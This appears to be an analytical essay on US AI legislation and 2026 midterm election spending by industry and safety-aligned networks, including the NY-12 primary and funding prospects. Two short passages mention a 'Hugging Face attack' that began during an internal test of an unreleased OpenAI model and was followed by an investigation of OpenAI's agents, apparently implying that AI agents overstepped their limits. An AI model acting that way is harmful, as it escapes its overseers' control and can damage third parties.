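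Whitesides had already worked with Pat Harrigan, a North Carolina Republican, on a bill to make the government track how far AI systems can improve themselves. Whitesides's office describes the bill as a direct response to the July letter from 1,300 employees of AI companies. It has not yet become law.

Committees may be a bigger obstacle than a lack of interest. The House sent the FRONTIER Act to both the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science Committee, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) showed no further action by early September. Lieu and Moran's AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the Department of Homeland Security order companies to slow or shut down dangerous AI systems, went to the Homeland Security Committee. The FRONTIER Act would give the Commerce Department a similar power. Hakeem Jeffries, the incoming speaker, has not ruled out a select panel on AI that could bring such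 proposals together, but some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against one to protect their jurisdictions.

Chuck Schumer, whom Senate Democrats re-elected as leader on 1 December, has not said whether he wants a joint House and Senate committee. Chris Van Hollen, whom he defeated, had supported one. Safety groups may have to build relationships on half a dozen committees without knowing which will write the final bill.

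Lieu wants Congress to pass his bill before the session ends on 3 January, but its gaps show the danger of hurrying. The bill excludes incidents during structured testing and covers only systems that companies offer to others. The Hugging Face attack, which OpenAI disclosed two days before he introduced the bill, began during an internal test and involved an unreleased model. A safety group that read the text closely could point this out to Lieu's staff, who might have time to fix the bill.

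The year-end defence bill is a more likely route for AI legislation, though mainly for chip controls. Members have circulated language from four export control bills, including one that would permanently ban sales of the most advanced AI chips to China. Republican Speaker Mike Johnson and Jeffries both support adding chip restrictions. The scandal over Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and a suspected Chinese intelligence asset strengthened the case for them, as did Trump's successful effort to have him reinstated. In early December it was still unclear which restrictions the final bill would include.

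## Election spending and new donors, 2025 to 2026

The Congress that takes up these bills in January will include dozens of members who had help from AI money. In the 2026 midterms, investors and executives who wanted light rules for AI spent tens of millions of dollars on candidates, and so did donors who wanted strict rules. Both sides were influenced by a method that the cryptocurrency industry had used two years earlier.

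### The crypto industry's example

Crypto companies and investors fund the super PAC Fairshake. It and its affiliates spent $133 million on congressional races in 2024, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates*. Fairshake first raised a very large fund, so candidates knew it could afford to attack them. It then spent heavily against a few critics of crypto, including $10 million against Katie Porter in California's Senate primary and $40 million to unseat Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio. Both lost. It also supported many friendly candidates in both parties, usually with much less money. Its advertisements seldom mentioned crypto and focused on whatever would sway voters.

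The Argument, a magazine, says the attacks on a few candidates probably made many other politicians hesitant to propose rules the industry disliked. Suppose a super PAC spends $40 million to defeat one senator, and 20 others then drop their support for a bill. It has influenced each of the 20 for $2 million without running an advertisement against any of them. But the warning works only if the other senators believe the money caused the defeat. Brown was a Democrat in a strongly Republican state, so he might have lost anyway.

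Doug Calidas of ARI told the Los Angeles Times early in 2026 that members of both parties were scared that AI companies would copy Fairshake, which the companies were already doing by then.

### Three networks and their donors

Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who founded the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, were among Fairshake's biggest donors. They became the biggest donors to Leading the Future, which launched in August 2025. The strategist Josh Vlasto worked for both groups. Brad Carson, ARI's president, and Chris Stewart, a former Republican congressman from Utah, set up Public First to oppose Leading the Future. Guardrails Alliance, which also formed to counter Leading the Future, gets money from AI industry employees and from unions of teachers and professors, according to *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026).

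| Network | Aim | Main known donors | How it works with the parties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | One light national set of rules that overrides state AI laws | Andreessen, Horowitz and their firm, $50 million; OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna, $25 million | Think Big supports Democrats; American Mission supports Republicans |
| Public First | Stricter rules for AI developers, and no federal override of state laws | Anthropic, at least $40 million; its chief executive Dario Amodei, $1 million | Jobs and Democracy supports Democrats; Defending Our Values supports Republicans |
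| Guardrails Alliance | Stronger rules, and defeat for candidates the AI industry supports | AI industry employees, two unions | Has opposed candidates from both parties |

Separate party branches let a network say very different things to different voters. American Mission praised a Texas candidate as a "MAGA warrior", while Think Big attacked a New York Democrat for his connection to President Trump's immigration crackdown.

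### Why Anthropic pays

Anthropic is the largest known donor on the safety side and would itself be subject to the laws Public First wants. Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026) reports that by October 2026 Anthropic had given at least $40 million to Public First Action, the network's nonprofit. Anthropic stipulated that the money could not be spent on elections (Sledge, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, 2026). This restriction probably matters less than it seems, because Anthropic's money can pay for the nonprofit's staff and issue advertising, leaving other donors' money free for candidates.

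Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) counts more than $180 million in gifts from AI developers, executives and investors to political groups before the midterms, and argues that such sums drown out everyone else. It makes no exception for Anthropic. Anthropic could gain from regulation in several ways. It already publishes a safety framework, so a law requiring one would require little change. A reputation for caution may also attract business customers and investors, and both Anthropic and OpenAI are preparing to sell shares to the public.

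The main evidence that Anthropic acted from conviction is that it was calling for stricter rules and opposing preemption before it gave Public First any money. Reuters points out that federal requirements could hurt AI companies' profits by slowing the release of new models. If Anthropic cared only about profit, it could have stayed quiet while Leading the Future's donors paid for a campaign that would have benefited Anthropic too.

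Anthropic could easily have both motives, and no public evidence distinguishes them. Its position on a rule that would burden it more than its rivals would be a better test. Its record in California is mixed, because it endorsed SB 53 but had earlier asked legislators to limit enforcement of the stronger SB 1047. Candidates have a more immediate problem, because opponents can accuse them of taking an AI company's money whatever Anthropic's motives are.

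### The primary in New York's 12th district

Alex Bores, the lead sponsor of New York's RAISE Act, ran in the June 2026 Democratic primary for a House seat in Manhattan. Leading the Future sought to defeat him as a warning to others. Its advertisements attacked him for having worked at Palantir, a data company that has contracts with the federal immigration enforcement agency. Bores replied that he had left Palantir because of its work for the agency, and pointed out that a Palantir co-founder had donated to Leading the Future.

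Safety donors then spent more than twice as much supporting him. Transformer listed the main sums the day after the vote:

| Who paid | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | More than $8 million | Against Bores |
| Jobs and Democracy, part of Public First | More than $13 million | For Bores |
| You Can Push Back, which the crypto executive Chris Larsen funds | $3.3 million | For Bores |
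| Dream NYC, a group of AI workers and others | $2.5 million | For Bores |
| Employees of AI companies, in direct donations | More than $450,000 | For Bores |
| Michael Bloomberg, former mayor of New York | At least $10 million | For Micah Lasher |

With 87% of the votes counted, Lasher had 39% and Bores 35%.

Leading the Future's money is a weak explanation for this result. When the group entered the race in November 2025, traders on the prediction market Kalshi gave Bores a 10% chance of winning and Lasher 61%. By the day before the vote, Bores was at 31% and Lasher at 68%. Bores also gained in the polls, where he was nine points behind in April and within four points in May. He gained ground during the attacks, although he might have gained more without them.

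Nathan Calvin of Encode thinks the attacks helped Bores. In Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026), he says that Bores was polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved, and that the backlash brought him within a few thousand votes of winning. The attacks did bring Bores national press coverage. But Calvin's group has an interest in making the attacks look foolish, and $19 million from safety groups must have helped too. Much of that money arrived late in the race, which makes its effect even harder to estimate.

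Lasher's advantages explain more. He was a protégé of Jerry Nadler, the retiring congressman, and had been Governor Hochul's policy director. Both endorsed him, and Bloomberg alone spent more for him than Leading the Future spent against Bores. Voters who cared about AI had no strong reason to reject Lasher, because he had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and wanted a national moratorium on building data centres.

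Neither network got what it had paid for. Lasher said in his victory speech that he would not take his cues from either of the two AI companies interested in the race. Adam Kovacevich, who heads a technology trade group, told Fortune (2026) that Public First had wanted to be able to say it had elected a vocal champion of AI regulation. Leading the Future didn't celebrate Bores's defeat in its public statement. The victory also cost the group a planned second gift of $25 million, which the Brockmans withdrew because OpenAI employees objected so strongly, according to NDTV Profit. That was three times what the group had spent on the race.

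### How much the groups spent

After the November election, Leading the Future said it had spent at least $54 million on the midterms, and Public First said it had spent more than $63 million. Federal Election Commission filings up to 6 November show much less. Gage uses them to put spending at $27.9 million by groups that want light regulation and $44.4 million by all the groups that want more regulation, including Guardrails Alliance.

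These federal figures cover independent expenditures, meaning money that groups spend to support or oppose federal candidates without coordinating with them. They leave out staff, polling, most issue advertising and state races, such as the one for governor of Florida, where Leading the Future spent over $2 million supporting Byron Donalds. A gift from one committee to another can appear under the recipient's name. Public First gave $3 million to a committee supporting Scott Wiener, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*. Without a breakdown from the groups, it is unclear whether these items explain the whole gap.

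Even counts from federal filings differ. White (2026), in *A crypto and AI money guide to election night*, found $79 million of AI spending across 68 House and Senate seats, about $7 million more than Gage found. The two trackers probably include different committees. In the South Carolina Senate race, estimates of the money supporting the Republican, Darline Graham, range from $3.2 million to $4.8 million. The groups' final reports for the election were due on 3 December and should settle some of these differences.

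In all these counts, groups wanting stricter rules had at least as much money as their opponents. These federal totals exclude the $65 million Meta separately planned to spend on state races. White found that $50.2 million of the AI money benefited Democrats and $28.8 million benefited Republicans. Safety groups had far more money than the Center for AI Policy could raise for lobbying a year earlier.

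### Why win rates mislead

Leading the Future supported 48 congressional candidates, and 41 (85%) had won when NDTV Profit published the count, with two races still undecided. Public First supported 17, and 10 (59%) won. Leading the Future looks much more effective on these figures.

A group can get a high win rate by choosing candidates who would win without its support. Suppose two groups spend money on elections without changing any result. Group A supports 40 candidates who are certain to win and 8 with an even chance, while Group B supports 5 certain winners and 12 with an even chance. On average, 44 of Group A's 48 candidates win (92%), compared with 11 of Group B's 17 (65%).

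Fairshake claimed to have backed winners in 86 of 93 races in 2026. In *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, White (2026) finds that it won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite but only 10 of the 18 expected to be close. About half of its money went to losers. Sherrod Brown returned to the Senate despite $64 million of crypto spending against him.

Leading the Future did even worse in close races. Gage lists three competitive general elections that it entered, and it lost all of them:

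| Candidate | Race | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Darline Graham, Republican | South Carolina Senate | Lost to Annie Andrews, who called her "Data Center Darline" |
| Aaron Flint, Republican | Montana's 1st district | Lost |
| Laurie Buckhout, Republican | North Carolina's 1st district | Lost |

Its one clearer success was in Florida, where Jared Moskowitz, a Democrat it had supported in his primary, kept a contested seat against Scott Singer, a Republican whom Public First supported.

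Both networks spent most of their money in primaries. Sledge found that by late October only 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general elections. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that Leading the Future then spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats. Primaries can be a sensible place to spend because turnout is low, many voters don't know the candidates, and in a safe seat the primary decides who goes to Congress. But a group that helps a candidate win a close primary should get credit only for that win, not for an easy general election victory afterwards.

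### Allowing for the Democratic wave

Democrats gained more than 40 House seats, so a candidate's party predicted the result better than the source of her money did. Public First's results split almost entirely by party. The four Democrats Gage names as receiving its support in the general election all won, including Wiener and Manny Rutinel, who had worked on Colorado's AI law. Of the five Republicans Gage names, only Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska won. White (2026) reports in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* that Ricketts also had $13.5 million in help from Fairshake.

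The political scientist Jake Grumbach told The New Republic's podcast that candidates of the same party now rise and fall together in such elections (Bacon, in *Democratic “Moderation” Isn’t What Produced the Wave*). Graham lost in South Carolina, which Donald Trump had won by 18 points in 2024. If a wave can overcome a margin that large, a few million dollars of advertising on either side may have little visible effect.

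The same caution applies to the most impressive record of the election. Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together, a similar group with links to the Democratic Party, campaigned against ten candidates between them in the general election, and all ten lost. (The total is 11 if Jon Husted of Ohio, whom both groups opposed, is counted twice.) Nine of the ten were Republicans, and the other was Jimmy Gomez, a California Democrat. The wave cannot explain his defeat, and Guardrails Alliance spent over $1 million against him, so his race is the best evidence that attacks on industry-supported candidates can work, although it is only one race.

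To measure the money's effect properly, a researcher would compare the candidates each network supported with others from the same party in similar districts. Nobody seems to have published that comparison.

Voters were unhappy about AI. In NBC's exit poll, two-thirds said it would do society more harm than good, and 56% called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. Local voters also opposed data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures. In September, AI had ranked only 22nd of 39 issues in David Shor's polling. The issue may have become more important to voters since then, but the two polls used different questions. Shor's ranked AI against other issues, whereas voters in the exit poll could call any number of issues a major factor. The exit poll also combined AI with data centres, which people often oppose because of electricity bills or noise. A legislator may therefore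 be able to address most of that anger by promising to stop a data centre, without regulating frontier models.

### What the candidates did with the help

Several winners have already disappointed Leading the Future, according to NDTV Profit. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of the group's top beneficiaries, called for federal guardrails after the election and said AI could "destroy our kids". Byron Donalds endorsed state AI regulation. Jimmy Panetta, a California Democrat who received nearly $600,000 in support, was closer to the group's position, stressing American innovation and competitiveness.

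The money spent on safe seats may still help Leading the Future. A grateful member will probably take its calls, and Kalla and Broockman found in an experiment that even small donors get better meetings. The group also has the easier task, since it mainly needs to prevent or weaken a law. Its spokesman pointed out after the election that AI regulation cannot pass the Senate without 60 votes.

But the threat that made Fairshake powerful has weakened. Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden, expects members to fear voters more than pro-AI spending. IBTimes UK's *'They're F**ked'* reports that crypto companies are now trying to repair their relations with Democrats. Elizabeth Warren, one of the industry's harshest critics, is expected to lead the Senate Banking Committee, and the companies still don't have the market law they spent years lobbying for. A group that attacks a party's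 candidates and loses antagonises the party without intimidating it.

### The money still to come

Far larger sums may soon be available. Stan (2026) reports in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that Coefficient Giving has helped its donors give away more than $4 billion in total, and that its chief executive, Alexander Berger, expects new AI fortunes to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy. That would be four or five times what the Gates Foundation spends each year.

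Most of it would go to other causes. But if 2% went to AI safety, that would be $800 million a year, about what the former Center for AI Policy employee thought the whole field was already spending.

Berger's figure is a projection that depends on Anthropic and OpenAI going public. Until then, many employees' wealth is mostly in shares they cannot easily sell. In late October 2026, Reuters reported that both companies were still preparing to list. Employees usually cannot sell until some months after a listing, so groups that hire now in expectation of this money could repeat the Center for AI Policy's mistake.

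The money would also create a new kind of dependence. Coefficient Giving granted $36 million to Redwood Research, one of the organisations that investigated OpenAI's agents after the Hugging Face attack. If future grants come from people who own shares in Anthropic or OpenAI, the budgets of organisations that check AI companies will depend on those companies' value. A strict law that lowered share prices would reduce the wealth of the donors who had campaigned for it.

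### Few funders or many

Anton Leicht thinks AI safety groups are badly prepared for this money. In *The Flood*, he argues that Washington has only a handful of organisations able to use it, and that most share one approach. When Anthropic wanted a political group to fund, few had experienced leaders. The groups that Anthropic and other donors chose became better known, which made it easier for them to raise more.

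Leicht thinks that sending money through so few channels is self-defeating. If one well-known network supports a candidate, its rival has a reason to spend against her, both to keep her out of Congress and to deny the network a victory. The rival doesn't need to spend as much, because it can present the network's funding as a scandal. The race becomes a fight about AI, and other candidates learn to avoid the subject. He says congressional leaders were already encouraging members not to take a position on AI.

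The New York primary supports only part of this. Leading the Future attacked first, and most of the safety money came in response, so it was the industry's spending that provoked the larger counterattack. In the general election, the two networks mostly avoided opposing each other. But Leicht is right that the fight made Bores's donors an issue, which must have been unwelcome to a candidate running against the influence of technology money.

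Leicht would prefer many separate groups, each suited to different politicians. A conservative worried about national security won't want help from a donor with roots in the Democratic Party, and a left-wing populist won't want it from anyone connected to an AI company. These groups need experienced staff with good reputations in Washington, tested messages, and some record of earlier work. All of that takes time, so Leicht wants future donors to announce what they would fund before they have the money. Existing foundations could meanwhile find founders and pay for polling. He accepts that senior political staff will not take tactical orders from donors, which many donors will dislike.

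One argument for concentration is that Democrats will write most technology regulation and few of them can risk opposing unions and child-safety groups, so money spent outside that coalition may achieve little. A large fund can also deter attacks. Some campaign professionals told Leicht that safety donors had to fight in New York, because otherwise Leading the Future would have gained Fairshake's reputation for ending careers. Ten small groups could not have raised $19 million for one primary. Negotiations are also simpler when legislators know who can speak for the safety side. If five groups give five different answers about preemption, a bill's sponsor can't tell which concession will win their support.

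Leicht replies that extra money soon stops helping once a group has its message and allies. He cites the $19 million that was not enough to win even a little-noticed primary. He also thinks nobody knows the best AI policy yet, so uniting behind one agenda could mean passing the wrong law.

Concentration seems right for defending a candidate under attack, where size matters most. For research, drafting and persuasion, Leicht seems right, because a bill still needs some Republican votes in the new Senate. A network that Republicans associate with Democrats will struggle to win those votes, as climate groups did in 2010.

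More organisations won't necessarily mean more independence. If ten new groups all get their money from Anthropic employees, reporters will describe them as one network, with some justification. Fewer groups with different kinds of donors, such as the unions and technology workers behind Guardrails Alliance, would be harder to dismiss.

### What money can buy in a year

A new donor can buy advertisements, polls and name recognition for a candidate within weeks. Hiring a lobbyist or former chief of staff gives the donor use of that person's contacts almost as quickly. Technical fellowships take several years to produce an adviser like Pete Wyckoff.

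Trust takes longer still to build, and even a very large sum may not buy lasting goodwill. The crypto industry spent about $10 million helping Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, win his Senate seat in 2024. He has since supported crypto legislation, but after the 2026 election he said the industry's leaders looked "like a bunch of hypocrites".
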